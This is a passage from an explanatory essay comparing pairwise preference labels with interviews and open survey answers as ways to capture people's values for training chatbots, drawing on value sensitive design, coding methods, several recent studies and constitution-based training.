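Zhang and colleagues report that the new method improved on the Bradley–Terry model by 0.16 on MultiPref. Its accuracy in predicting individual raters' choices was almost the same, at 66.4% compared with 66.3%. Even at its best, the model ranks a diverging pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about 35% of the time.

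The model may be good enough to find cases for people to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a public test for chatbots, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and the test's automatic judge always preferred the answer that complied. Eight of the 50 were unclear requests. In six of those, a chatbot had asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred a different answer in five.

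The predicted spread of scores for each answer does not show how raters compare the two. Suppose half the raters give A a 5 and B a 1, and the other half do the reverse. Every rater has a strong preference, and the group is split evenly. Now suppose half give both answers a 5 and the other half give both a 1. The raters differ only in strictness, and nobody prefers either answer. Each answer has the same distribution of scores in both cases, so a model that predicts each answer's scores separately would make the same predictions for both.

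A spread of labels also doesn't distinguish wavering from disagreement unless the training data includes repeat judgements by the same raters, and it doesn't show which users would prefer which answer. A developer who knows that the two answers about the sister divide people still doesn't know whether to change the assistant's behaviour, ask each user or rewrite the raters' instructions. Some raters may take "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean comforting, even if they agree on what the user needs. Each rater could make the same choice every time, so repeat judgements wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding, but an interviewer could ask raters what they took the word to mean.

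## How a semi-structured interview draws out values

Since the mid-1990s, researchers have developed value sensitive design, an approach to building technology around human values. One of its methods is a semi-structured interview meant to draw out values with prepared questions and unscripted follow-ups. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) define a value as something important in people's lives, especially something with moral weight.

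### Whom to interview

Value sensitive design distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but rarely or never use it. In the sister case, the user is a direct stakeholder. The sister and a neighbour the user asks to knock on her door are indirect stakeholders. The person who labels the pair is usually a paid rater, not one of these people.

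The list of indirect stakeholders can become very long. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to write down as many groups as they can, then prioritize those the technology affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue is involved, and large groups it affects somewhat. The sister would be a priority because the chatbot's advice could bring an unwanted visitor to her door.

An interviewer can also ask one person to consider a situation from two positions. In a study of a phone app for monitoring teenagers, participants first answered as a parent who used the app, then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent used it. The interviewer could likewise have someone judge the two answers as the worried user and then as the sister. A person who approves of driving over may feel differently when imagining the visit as the sister.

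People with little power over a system, such as factory workers whose employer is about to install it, may not speak freely about it. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) list power among eight major challenges for the method. Raters would be in a similar position if the interviewer came from the company that pays them.

### Preparing the questions

Friedman and colleagues warn that people have many concepts they can't describe on request, so a direct question like "What does respect mean to you?" may not draw out what a person thinks. They recommend working out beforehand what a value involves, then asking about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done. A choice the person has just made between two chatbot answers would be a good subject.

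Concrete cases also matter because a value's importance depends on the situation. In *Elicitation of situated values*, Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011) discuss a system that detects falls in a nursing home. A resident may value privacy in general but give some of it up for safety, so a list of the resident's values with privacy at the top would mislead the designer.

Designers can write a value scenario for technology that doesn't exist yet, a short story that follows the effects of a product beyond its first use. In one, a father secretly installs a tracking app on his son's phone. He finds it reassuring, but he also learns things about his son's best friend that the friend's parents probably don't know. Then the son finds out, and his relationship with his father never fully recovers. An interviewer could stop at each point and ask whether the father's behaviour is still all right.

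Interviewers can also use physical models to draw out values. In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues asked heart patients about ways to stop strangers from tampering with wireless implants while still giving emergency staff access. They showed each patient rough models of eight systems, including wristbands and a tattooed password. The models helped patients distinguish the systems, although some reacted to how a model looked instead of how the system would work.

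Interviewers can also change one condition at a time. Researchers studying public records asked people how comfortable they would be with others searching the records by state, by city, by postcode and by home address. In the sister case, the interviewer could ask about a silence of a day, a week and a month. The point where the answer changes defines the exception more exactly than "if she might be in danger".

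### An invented interview about the sister

In a hypothetical interview, the interviewer shows the rater who chose answer B the prompt and both answers again, and asks whether it would be all right for the assistant to tell the user to drive over. "Not really," the rater says. The interviewer asks why not, and the rater says, "She's stopped answering, and that's up to her." When the interviewer asks why that matters, the rater says, "She's an adult. She gets to decide who she talks to."

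An interviewer often has to ask "why?" more than once to get from a choice to the reason for it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who objects to video monitoring at home. When first asked why, the person explains that the family can know that visitors come, but not who they are. When asked why again, the person mentions a new friend whom they want to keep private. Pommeranz and colleagues describe someone who wants to work from home because it lets her decide where she works. Further questions show that she wants to govern herself, which a researcher would call autonomy, a word she never uses herself.

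To find out how strong the preference is, the interviewer asks, "What would you give up for it?" The rater would put up with one extra question from the chatbot, "but not five", so the preference is mild. Asking this directly helps because few of the people Pommeranz and colleagues interviewed mentioned trade-offs on their own.

The interviewer looks for exceptions by asking, "When would you say otherwise?" The rater answers, "If she was ill, or if this wasn't like her." The interviewer then varies the length of the silence. The rater still chooses B if it lasts a day or a week, but switches to A if it lasts a month.

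Finally, the interviewer asks, "How sure are you?" The rater answers, "Not very. I don't know if she often goes quiet." The rater is unsure about the facts. The interviewer can check this during the interview by saying that the sister often goes quiet and seeing whether the rater becomes confident about B.

Friedman and colleagues suggest another probe for conflicts between values. The interviewer might say that some people want the assistant to ask first because the sister's wishes matter, while others want the user to go because waiting could be dangerous. The interviewer would then ask which view is closer to the rater's own, and why. This is also a pairwise comparison, but of reasons instead of texts. It is better asked after the open questions, because it gives the rater reasons they might not have thought of.

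Raters may also contradict themselves. This one might defend the sister's right to be left alone and then suggest phoning her employer. Counsellors who advised Pommeranz and colleagues on a tool for reflecting on values recommended politely asking people to say more instead of pointing out a contradiction. The rater may turn out to have an exception they hadn't yet put into words.

### Cognitive interviews

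All these probes depend on the rater having understood the original question as the developer meant it. Survey researchers check this with cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understood a question and arrived at their answer. They may think aloud while answering, or the interviewer may ask them afterwards what a word meant to them or have them rephrase the question.

Suppose two raters disagree on which answer about the sister is more helpful. In a cognitive interview, the rater who chose A might say, "Helpful means it gives you something to do," and the one who chose B might say, "Helpful means you feel listened to." If both think this user needs comfort, they disagree only about what "helpful" means, and the developer should rewrite the instructions before drawing conclusions about the raters' values.

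The interviewer can also ask whose standard the rater applied. The rater might have chosen the answer they would want themselves, the one they thought the company wanted, or the one they thought a machine should learn. It also helps to ask what situation they pictured when they read the prompt.

Cognitive interviews are most useful before large-scale labelling begins. A developer can interview a few raters, rewrite any unclear instructions and test the new version on different people. If raters still disagree once they understand "helpful" in the same way, their disagreement is more likely to be about what the assistant should do. But thinking aloud may make people read more carefully than they would at work, so the developer could miss misunderstandings caused by haste.

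### From recording to codes

Researchers usually record and transcribe interviews, then code them by giving each relevant passage a short tag. They can start with a list of codes or create codes as they read. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) took the second approach with research papers instead of interviews, and grouped the codes into categories and then broader themes. They generally tagged whole passages instead of single sentences to keep the surrounding context.

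In value sensitive design, researchers typically develop the codes from both the data and their prior analysis of the subject. Their codebook gives each code a label, a definition and up to three sample responses. The 36-page codebook for a study of cameras in a public square defines privacy as a claim to control what others learn about oneself, and has a separate code for property. One person said being looked at involved "a different property right" in their image. The codebook lists this under property, but another researcher might well have coded it as privacy.

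A second coder can show how much the results depend on such decisions. Researchers often measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 passages and each tags ten as "respect", but only five of these are the same. They agree on 90 passages, counting the 85 that neither tagged. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82, so kappa is only 0.44.

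Denning and colleagues report a kappa of 0.754 for their interviews with 13 patients. This figure covers answers that fit a fixed set of options, such as whether a patient liked a system, but not the reasons patients gave, which are harder to code consistently.

For the invented interview, the coded record might look like this:

| Part of the judgment | Preference label | Interview code | Rater's words |
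|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | B over A | Ask first | "I'd go with the one that asks." |
| Reason | – | Respect for her choice | "She gets to decide who she talks to." |
| Strength | – | Mild | One extra question, "but not five" |
| Exception | – | Possible danger | "If she was ill, or if this wasn't like her" |
| Doubt | – | Unsure of the facts | "I don't know if she often goes quiet." |

### What a tag leaves out

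If researchers keep only the codes from an interview, they can lose the same things that preference labels leave out. Pommeranz and colleagues had six people photograph important things in their lives and then discuss the pictures. To compare the interviews with a standard questionnaire, they matched what people said to its ten values. "Fun", "enjoyment" and "happiness" all became hedonism, while "creativity", "freedom" and "work-life balance" became self-direction. Someone who wants to invent things and someone who wants to be home by five would therefore get the same code.

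Labels can also omit the conditions attached to a value. One participant, a busy manager, had photographed a traffic jam because he found it relaxing to sit alone in the car, but only if he was on time. The tag "relaxation" leaves out that condition. Another participant had refused two contracts that didn't fit the philosophy of his new company, even though he needed clients. The researchers reasonably call this self-direction, but the label doesn't show how much he gave up for it.

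Denning and colleagues asked patients separately which systems they liked and which they disliked. They coded patients who both liked and disliked a system as "neither", the same code they used for patients who had no reaction. An evenly split set of preference labels similarly doesn't distinguish someone who is torn from someone who is indifferent.

Codes for values can also hide whether a comment was positive or negative. Some patients praised a bracelet engraved with a password because the password would protect the implant. Others criticised it because a stranger could read the password. Both comments are about security, so counting passages with that code would show that patients cared about security but not whether they thought the bracelet provided it.

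An interview, unlike a click, leaves a transcript. If researchers keep the transcripts and later decide that the code "relaxation" was too broad, they can reread the passages and code them again.

### Statements without a common scale

The invented interview produces a conditional rule and a reason for it: ask first, because the sister decides whom she talks to, unless she is ill or the silence is unlike her. If five yes-or-no facts about the sister might matter, they combine into 32 situations, and the rule covers all of them. With preference labels, a developer would have to collect comparisons across these situations and hope that the model inferred the same rule. But the rater probably hasn't thought about all 32 and might revise the rule for some of them.

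The statements have no common scale. One rater's "mild" may be stronger than another's "fairly strong", and a willingness to answer one extra question can't be converted into a willingness to drive for two hours. Counts of how often people mention a value aren't comparable either, because some people talk more and interviewers follow up on some subjects more than others.

Interviews don't come with a probability model like Bradley–Terry, so no formula gives the chance that someone who chose option B but is "not very" sure about it will choose it again tomorrow. To fit a reward model to such statements, a developer has to add assumptions about how words relate to choices.

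### Strong objections and mild wishes

Designers still have to make decisions from this material, and the value dams and flows technique is one way to do so without a common scale. They first remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects to; these objections are the dams. Among the remaining options, they favour those that many people find appealing, which are the flows. In a 2007 project at a large software company, Miller and colleagues used the technique to choose features for a shared store of code and knowledge, and to choose the company's rules for using it.

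A preference label gives a strong objection the same weight as a mild preference, which is why the minority lost in the earlier 60–40 example. If that minority told an interviewer they strongly objected to A, a designer using dams and flows would drop A.

Denning and colleagues applied a version of the technique to the answers of 11 patients. These are the results for five of the eight systems:

| System | Patients who liked it | Patients who disliked it |
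|---|---|---|
| Wristband that also calls for help in an emergency | 5 | 3 |
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient | 3 | 0 |
| Implant that senses an emergency and unlocks itself | 3 | 2 |
| Password tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary password tattoo | 1 | 6 |

A designer who counted only likes would choose the emergency wristband. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have set the threshold for a dam at around 7–10% of stakeholders. One objector among 11 patients is already 9%, so the threshold, strictly applied, would rule out every system that any patient disliked. Of the eight systems, that would leave only the device for medical staff, which only three patients liked.

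The researchers therefore looked for a set of systems instead of a single winner. They started with the staff device, so that every patient had at least one option they didn't dislike, and added the emergency wristband. They then added the ultraviolet tattoo, despite its ratings, because the two patients who liked it liked neither of the others. With all three available, 9 of the 11 patients had a system they liked. But if several systems are in use, emergency staff may lose time working out which one a patient has.

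Patients in this study said only whether they disliked a system, although value dams are meant for strong objections. One Jewish patient associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps and spoke of "immediate horror", while another patient thought the tattoo looked too busy. Readers can see the difference between these objections in the transcripts but not in a count of dislikes.

Dams also give small groups a lot of power. If 8% of people strongly object to a chatbot discussing contraception, a strict rule would remove a service that many others need. Friedman and colleagues describe the right threshold as an open research question. A small study may also miss an objection. If 8% of a population objects to an option, a random group of 11 people has a 40% chance of including no objectors, and a 95% chance of including at least one requires 36 interviews.

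## What interviews and open answers have found, and what they miss

The people who rated chatbot conversations for the PRISM dataset also answered a survey question in which they imagined instructing an AI model and described, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale analysed all 1,500 answers, which came from English speakers in 75 countries. They tagged each answer with values from a list of about 50, and noted whether the person wanted each value, rejected it or had mixed feelings about it.

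These are short survey answers, not interviews. They average about 40 words, nobody asked follow-up questions, and the typical respondent finished the survey of roughly 20 questions in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that a single reward model is unlikely to capture what people wrote, but they didn't train one, so they didn't measure how much it would miss.

| Subject | Mentioned it | Of those: in favour | Mixed | Against |
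|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Influencing users' opinions | 19% | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| Human-likeness | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Customisation | 14% | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Guardrails, or limits on what the AI will say | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

### Shared words and different reasons

Most people who asked for truthfulness just used words like "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained what they meant wanted different things. Some wanted the assistant to present every side so they could decide for themselves. Others wanted cited sources, preferably the consensus of experts, and a smaller group wanted peer review or fact-checking. Some wanted knowledge even when it is unpopular.

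Suppose one answer about a disputed diet gives only the expert consensus, while another also presents the critics. People in the first two groups might pick different answers, both out of concern for truth. A developer who had told raters to choose the more truthful answer would see only that they disagreed.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also cite the Global AI Dialogues, in which people from Nigeria, Germany and Japan broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to mean good output, while German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalisation.

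In a group discussion, a moderator can ask what someone meant. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four communities in the United States: women, Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Participants first rated the appropriateness of chatbot replies on a seven-point scale and wrote down their reasons. They then talked about the replies for 90 minutes, rating each one again after discussing it. In one reply, a chatbot blamed the small number of African Americans in technology on unequal access to computers and the internet. One participant called this "partly correct" but objected that it ignored how states "don't provide the same services to black schools." A middling score would have shown the developers that something was wrong with the reply, but not what to add.

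Values are harder to identify when people have to name them. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who use language models for research to keep a diary of occasions when a response didn't fit the situation. Two weeks later, the participants discussed their entries in workshops of about three hours. One person had asked a model how to handle distress among research participants, and it suggested that a study of lived experience should include people in the middle of a mental health crisis. That person's group later set the goal of working carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people.

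Arzberger and colleagues found that values rarely came up explicitly and became visible through breakdowns like this one. Even with the diaries in front of them, participants often struggled to say which value an episode had put at risk. This supports the advice in value sensitive design to start from concrete events.

A single follow-up question can also change the reason that a researcher records. In December 2025, Anthropic used a version of its model Claude to interview 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Many began by talking about productivity, but spoke about their lives outside work when the interviewer asked what this would make possible for them. A survey with one answer box would probably have recorded "efficiency" for an office worker in Colombia who valued being able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks.

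### How strongly people mean it

These studies are least useful for judging how strongly people hold their values. Respondents in PRISM wrote "always" and "prioritise above all else", but some people may use "always" only for ordinary emphasis. Bergman and colleagues turned their discussions into 38 rules for chatbots. They included a rule if either of the two researchers who analysed the notes had found it, so a passing remark could be listed alongside a demand that every group had made. The list doesn't include a way to choose between rules when being harmless makes an answer less helpful, which Bergman and colleagues leave for later work.

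Several participants settled one such conflict themselves, saying that a chatbot should be polite and considerate, but never at the expense of the facts. This ranks accuracy above politeness, but it doesn't show how large a factual error would have to be to justify a rude answer.

People may recognise the right strength more easily than they can state it. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a companion chatbot for about a month, then held a long semi-structured interview with each. During the interview, participants read AI-written replies to questions about wealth, community and their own lives, and rated each reply from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). They did not know that a model had based some replies on their chats and written others to express the opposite of their values. On the personal questions, the replies based on chats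 averaged 4.83 and the opposites averaged 2.27.

Participants accepted a reply most readily when it matched both the point they would have made and how strongly they would have made it. This finding could be useful for a chatbot that mimics one user, but it is less useful to a developer who has to weigh one person's strong view against another's.

### Conditions and limits

Some PRISM respondents attached conditions to what they wanted. One wrote that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and another ruled out abusive language "unless expressly requested". Others set absolute limits, such as never recommending anything "underhanded, unfair or illegal".

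The question asked for principles that the AI would always try to follow, but it also invited people to say how the AI should behave in different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling. The answers therefore show that people can state conditions when asked, but not how often they would think of them unprompted. The nearest thing to a count of answers that state conditions is the customisation tag, which 12% of respondents received for a positive mention, but it also covers people who only wanted a chatbot that adapts to them.

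Absolute limits can also conflict. One respondent wrote that the AI should never refuse to discuss a certain topic, while many others wanted guardrails. A developer could turn a "never" into a fixed rule, as suggested earlier, but the same model could not satisfy both this respondent and those who wanted guardrails.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) separates limits from goals from the start. The researchers held two online dialogues with a representative sample of the US public about how a chatbot should handle mental health, including suicide. They asked separately for good outcomes, bad outcomes and values that should constrain how the chatbot pursues those outcomes, and received more than 1,000 statements. Participants voted on the statements, and a model predicted the votes they had not cast, so the totals are partly estimates.

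The most detailed evidence on conditions comes from interviews about kidney allocation, separate from the study of 404 people described earlier. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) showed 20 members of the US public pairs of patients and asked them to choose who should get the kidney and explain why. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other rules in which a patient feature's importance changed with its size.

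Suppose someone thinks waiting time matters only after five years. The difference between one year and four doesn't affect their choice, while the difference between four and seven may decide it. Models of moral preferences often give every additional year the same weight, so they treat the two differences as equal. A more flexible model could find the threshold, given enough comparisons on both sides of five years. In an interview, the person can state the threshold in a sentence, although they may not always follow it.

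### Doubt and disagreement

Six of the 20 people in the kidney interviews said they were unsure about some of their decisions, partly because they lacked information about the patients. Four changed their opinions as they talked. Keswani and colleagues interpret these changes as learning, which the larger study could not establish from choices alone. Some of the changes may also have come from having to explain a choice to a stranger. If so, the interviews altered the preferences they were meant to record.

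The written answers suggest that some disagreement comes from people firmly wanting opposite things. Some people who wanted a human-like AI asked for warmth and natural conversation, and one said that "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the AI to keep its distance, and a few called human-like behaviour "very creepy" or feared that it would replace relationships between people. There were 131 people for it and 76 against. If they all labelled pairs according to these views, the Bradley–Terry model would fit a gap of $\ln(131/76)$, or 0.54, in favour of the human-like answer and apply it to every user, including those who opposed human-like AI.

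One person can also hold opposing views. A participant in the study by Yun and colleagues gave high ratings both to replies based on their own chats and to the supposed opposites of those replies, because each captured a different side of their outlook. Anthropic reports that people often expressed both hope and alarm in the same interview. An Israeli lawyer valued AI for saving time on contracts but feared losing the ability to read them without help.

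Interviews can also help explain why raters disagree. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities judged AI-generated stories individually, then discussed where their judgments had matched or differed in three focus groups per community. The first session covered stories they broadly agreed on, which helped each group find shared words for what made a story fit its culture. But after settling on those words first, members may use them to describe later disagreements even if they originally judged the stories by something else.

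### How much an interview predicts

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much interviews reveal about what a person will say or do next. An AI voice interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, asking questions from an existing study of American lives and follow-ups of its own. The participants also completed surveys and played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with a stranger.

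In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different information about each participant and had it answer as that person would. They tested it on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, and withheld each person's answer to the question it had to predict. They also removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The participants answered again two weeks later, which shows how well people's first answers predict their second.

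| Information about the person | Correct survey answers | Average error in games, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer or average choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics, such as age and party | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
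| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Always guessing the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time, and people match their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The accuracy of predictions based on the interview is halfway between those two figures. The short self-description, which is similar in length to the PRISM answers, didn't improve accuracy, but it covered the person's background and personality, not how they wanted anything to behave.

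A widely quoted accuracy of 85% comes from an earlier version of the study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was normalised by dividing the model's accuracy by how accurately participants repeated their own answers. The same calculation now gives 87% for interviews, but it also gives 75% for a model that has no information about the person and always picks the most common answer.

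The interviews did no better overall than the survey answers, but combining the two added more than three points, so they contained partly different information. Interviews were better for predicting answers about background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes. A developer who wants to predict attitudes might therefore do as well with closed questions, at least when the interview is about a person's life in general. An interview about chatbots might have predicted opinions of chatbots better.

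Much of the two-hour interview was also unnecessary for predicting survey answers. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. When they reduced the interviews to bullet points, accuracy was 68.7%, so a summary can keep most of the predictive information.

In the games, no kind of information about a person made the predictions better than assuming the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The model may also be at fault, since it tended to choose whatever earned the most, no matter whom it was imitating. None of the tests involved choosing between two chatbot answers, so the results don't show how well an interview would predict a preference label.

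### Who takes part

| Study | Participants | How researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Arzberger and colleagues | 12 users of language models in research | The researchers' academic networks |
| Yun and colleagues | 20 people in their twenties | Personal and professional networks |
| Keswani and colleagues | 20 US adults | An online panel |
| Bergman and colleagues | 44 people from four US communities | A recruitment firm |
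| Park and colleagues | 1,052 US adults | Quotas for age, race, party and other traits |
| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users | An open invitation to account holders |

Small samples can show that something exists but give little information about how common it is. Ten of the 20 people in the kidney interviews used thresholds. Even if those 20 had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with anywhere from about 27% to 73% of the public using them.

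A huge sample nearly removes that uncertainty, but not the bias from who chooses to answer. In Anthropic's study, the largest category was the 18.8% who most wanted "professional excellence", and the random error on that figure is about 0.3 points. But everyone in the study had a Claude account and was willing to discuss AI with an AI, and 81% of them said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted. People who had tried a chatbot and given up on it, or who had never wanted one, would have lowered that figure but were much less likely to take part. The sister in the running example, an indirect stakeholder, would not have been invited unless she used Claude herself.

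### Who asks

An interviewer's questions shape the answers. Anthropic's interviewer asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then asked about the hope behind their answer. We can't tell from the transcripts whether the second question uncovered people's real reasons or suggested to them that wanting to be productive was not a good enough reason by itself.

An AI interviewer asks thousands of people questions in a similar way, and Yun and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may feel less pressure to give a respectable answer to a chatbot. In pilot tests by Park and colleagues, transcripts from the AI interviewer were as useful for prediction as those from trained human interviewers. But in Anthropic's study, Claude both conducted the interviews and sorted the answers, so a blind spot in the model could affect both steps. Claude also assigned each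 person a single main wish, so someone who wanted both more time and more money had to go into one category. This loses information in the same way a majority label does.

The rules people ask for also depend on what researchers show them. Bergman and colleagues tagged the rules from the focus groups and those of three AI developers by topic. Avoiding harm made up 10.6% of the tags for the groups' rules, compared with 30.5% to 73.3% for the developers'. Impartiality made up 21.3% for the groups and at most 4.2% for any developer. These differences may partly reflect what the communities care about, but the researchers had also left out the most toxic chatbot replies to protect participants, who therefore had less reason to ask for rules against them. The replies they did see were mostly about identity, where people naturally ask for impartiality.

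Involving people before the questions are written can reduce this problem. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, had community members and health experts help choose the categories for judging answers. The resulting judgments still depend on who took part at that stage.

### What people leave out

Only 2% of the PRISM respondents asked for privacy, but others may care about it too. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these top-of-mind answers, which depend on what people have recently seen or heard, and note that people may not mention what they take for granted. After Yun and colleagues showed 20 participants maps of their own lives built from casual chats, 17 said they worried about companies using such technology to profile people's values. The two groups are very different, but so were the prompts. The PRISM question never mentioned privacy, whereas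 Yun and colleagues asked their question just after demonstrating how to invade it.

People also tend to say what they want without saying what they would give up for it. Among the PRISM respondents, 49% asked for truthfulness and 23% for friendliness or care, but they weren't asked how much of one they would give up for the other. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a finding that training a model to be warmer makes it less accurate, so a developer may have to choose between the two. In the workshops by Arzberger and colleagues, only one of the four groups explicitly brought up a trade-off between values, in this case reliability and sustainability.

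### How far coders agree

Two people may find different values in the same answer. Sepúlveda Coelho coded the full PRISM set, and a second person independently coded a tenth of it. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.49. At that kappa, if two coders each give a tag to 23% of answers, the second gives it to only about 61% of the answers the first tagged. The finding that 23% wanted friendliness or care therefore depends partly on how one person read the answers. The coders had stable but different ideas of what some tags meant, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think writing the codebook together would have helped.

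A language model agreed with the first coder slightly better, at 0.55 on the same sample, although it applied tags more freely. Other researchers report no agreement figure. Yun and colleagues' coders discussed the passages they quoted until they fully agreed, and Bergman and colleagues' coders did the same when they sorted the rules. Arzberger and colleagues chose not to calculate agreement because they regard different readings of a value as part of the finding. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but if researchers publish only the agreed codes, readers can't see where the coders first disagreed.

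Comparisons aren't obviously more reliable than interviews. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices after three days, they chose the same side 68% of the time, a kappa of about 0.36 if half of the repeated choices would match by chance. The researchers had also discarded 151 of the study's 972 original judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other problems. The two kappas don't show which method is better, because one measures the reading of a fixed text and the other the stability of a choice, but they do make it hard to dismiss interviews as uniquely subjective.

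### What comparisons record better

When raters compare two answers, they have to trade off things they value. If one answer is warm but contains an error and the other is accurate but curt, a rater who wants both warmth and accuracy has to choose between them. A developer who collects many such comparisons can estimate how much accuracy raters will give up for warmth, as long as they notice the errors.

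Comparisons also capture reactions that people might never think to describe. *Tracing How Annotators Think* describes a rater who compared two chatbot replies, focused on one reply's odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and chose that reply. People would be unlikely to mention valuing such a claim in an interview. They can also recognize a joke that works or a sentence that sounds condescending, but could hardly specify either beforehand. Interviewers can show people real text too, as several of these studies did, but then they are relying on the same strength that comparisons have. And if people misreport their reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, the explanation they give after a choice at least doesn't distort the choice itself.

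Everyone who compares a pair also sees the same two texts, and there is no interviewer they might try to please. *Tracing How Annotators Think* cites earlier research in which people varied less when they compared texts than when they rated them separately, but adds that people's comparisons still differ a great deal.

A real reaction isn't always one the person would stand by. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked a random 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Interviews would probably have missed this, since people can't report errors they didn't notice. But a reward model trained on those choices would learn to give higher scores to answers with more mistakes, even if both users had asked for truthfulness in the survey. Another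 user dismissed correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. For that person, the label and the stated wish for truth might agree and still both favor inaccurate answers.

### Studies that use both methods

Several of these studies used more than one method with the same people. Participants in the kidney interviews made pairwise choices and explained them, and those in the focus groups rated chatbot replies before discussing them. Yun and colleagues' participants filled in a standard questionnaire on values, and a model predicted their answers from their chats. When they compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. But none of these studies trained one model on people's comparisons and another on their interviews, then tested both on new choices by the same people.

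The experiments by Morris and colleagues with homes and films came closer, but they used people's choices only to check what people reported. PRISM would allow a rough test with chatbots, since it contains a written statement and a set of judgments from each person, though the statements may be too short for the test to be fair.

A better experiment would interview people about chatbots, have them label pairs, and test whether the interviews or the labels better predict their choices on new pairs. It would need a repeat session, like the one Park and colleagues held, to show how predictable those choices are. It should also give both methods the same budget. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. At $0.50 per label, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example, $60 would buy 120 comparisons. When Pitis and colleagues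 tested simulated users, 32 choices were enough for a useful profile, so 120 might well predict everyday choices better than an interview does. The interview would be most likely to predict better on pairs that depend on a rare exception, such as a sister who may be in danger, because none of the 120 comparisons might include it.

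## Turning interview material into a training signal

An interview can change a chatbot's behaviour only if a developer turns it into a training signal, either text for the model to learn from or a score for each answer. In the invented interview, the rater explained why the assistant should ask first, how mild the preference was, when it would change and what the rater was unsure about. Much of this can be lost in the conversion.

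### Written principles

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, for language models to apply. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two stages of training. First, the model criticises its own answers using the principles and revises them, and developers train it on the revisions. It then writes pairs of answers, and a judge model decides which answer in each pair better fits a randomly chosen principle. The judge's probabilities for the two answers become the label, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

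Suppose the principle is to respect people outside the conversation, and the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to answer B about the sister. Anyone can read the reason in the constitution, but the training record contains only the prompt, the two answers and 0.8. Like a choice rate, that probability doesn't measure how much the difference between the answers matters.

The random draw also creates hidden context, because the reward model doesn't receive the principle the judge used. If another principle says to protect people from harm, the judge may choose B under the first principle and A under the second. The reward model then learns a mixture of the two, much as it would from raters who disagree. It reliably learns an exception for danger only if someone writes that exception into the principle.

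Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had the public supply the principles. They asked 1,002 US adults to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and to add statements of their own. The participants wrote 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil. They then sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement $s$ by

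$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2}, s)$$

A statement scores close to zero if nearly everyone in either group declines to support it, so the larger group can't outvote the smaller one. The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72. If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74 and passes, however strongly the other 14% object. The value dams technique would remove it if those objections were strong enough. The votes don't record how strongly people feel or why, so that information is lost before training starts.

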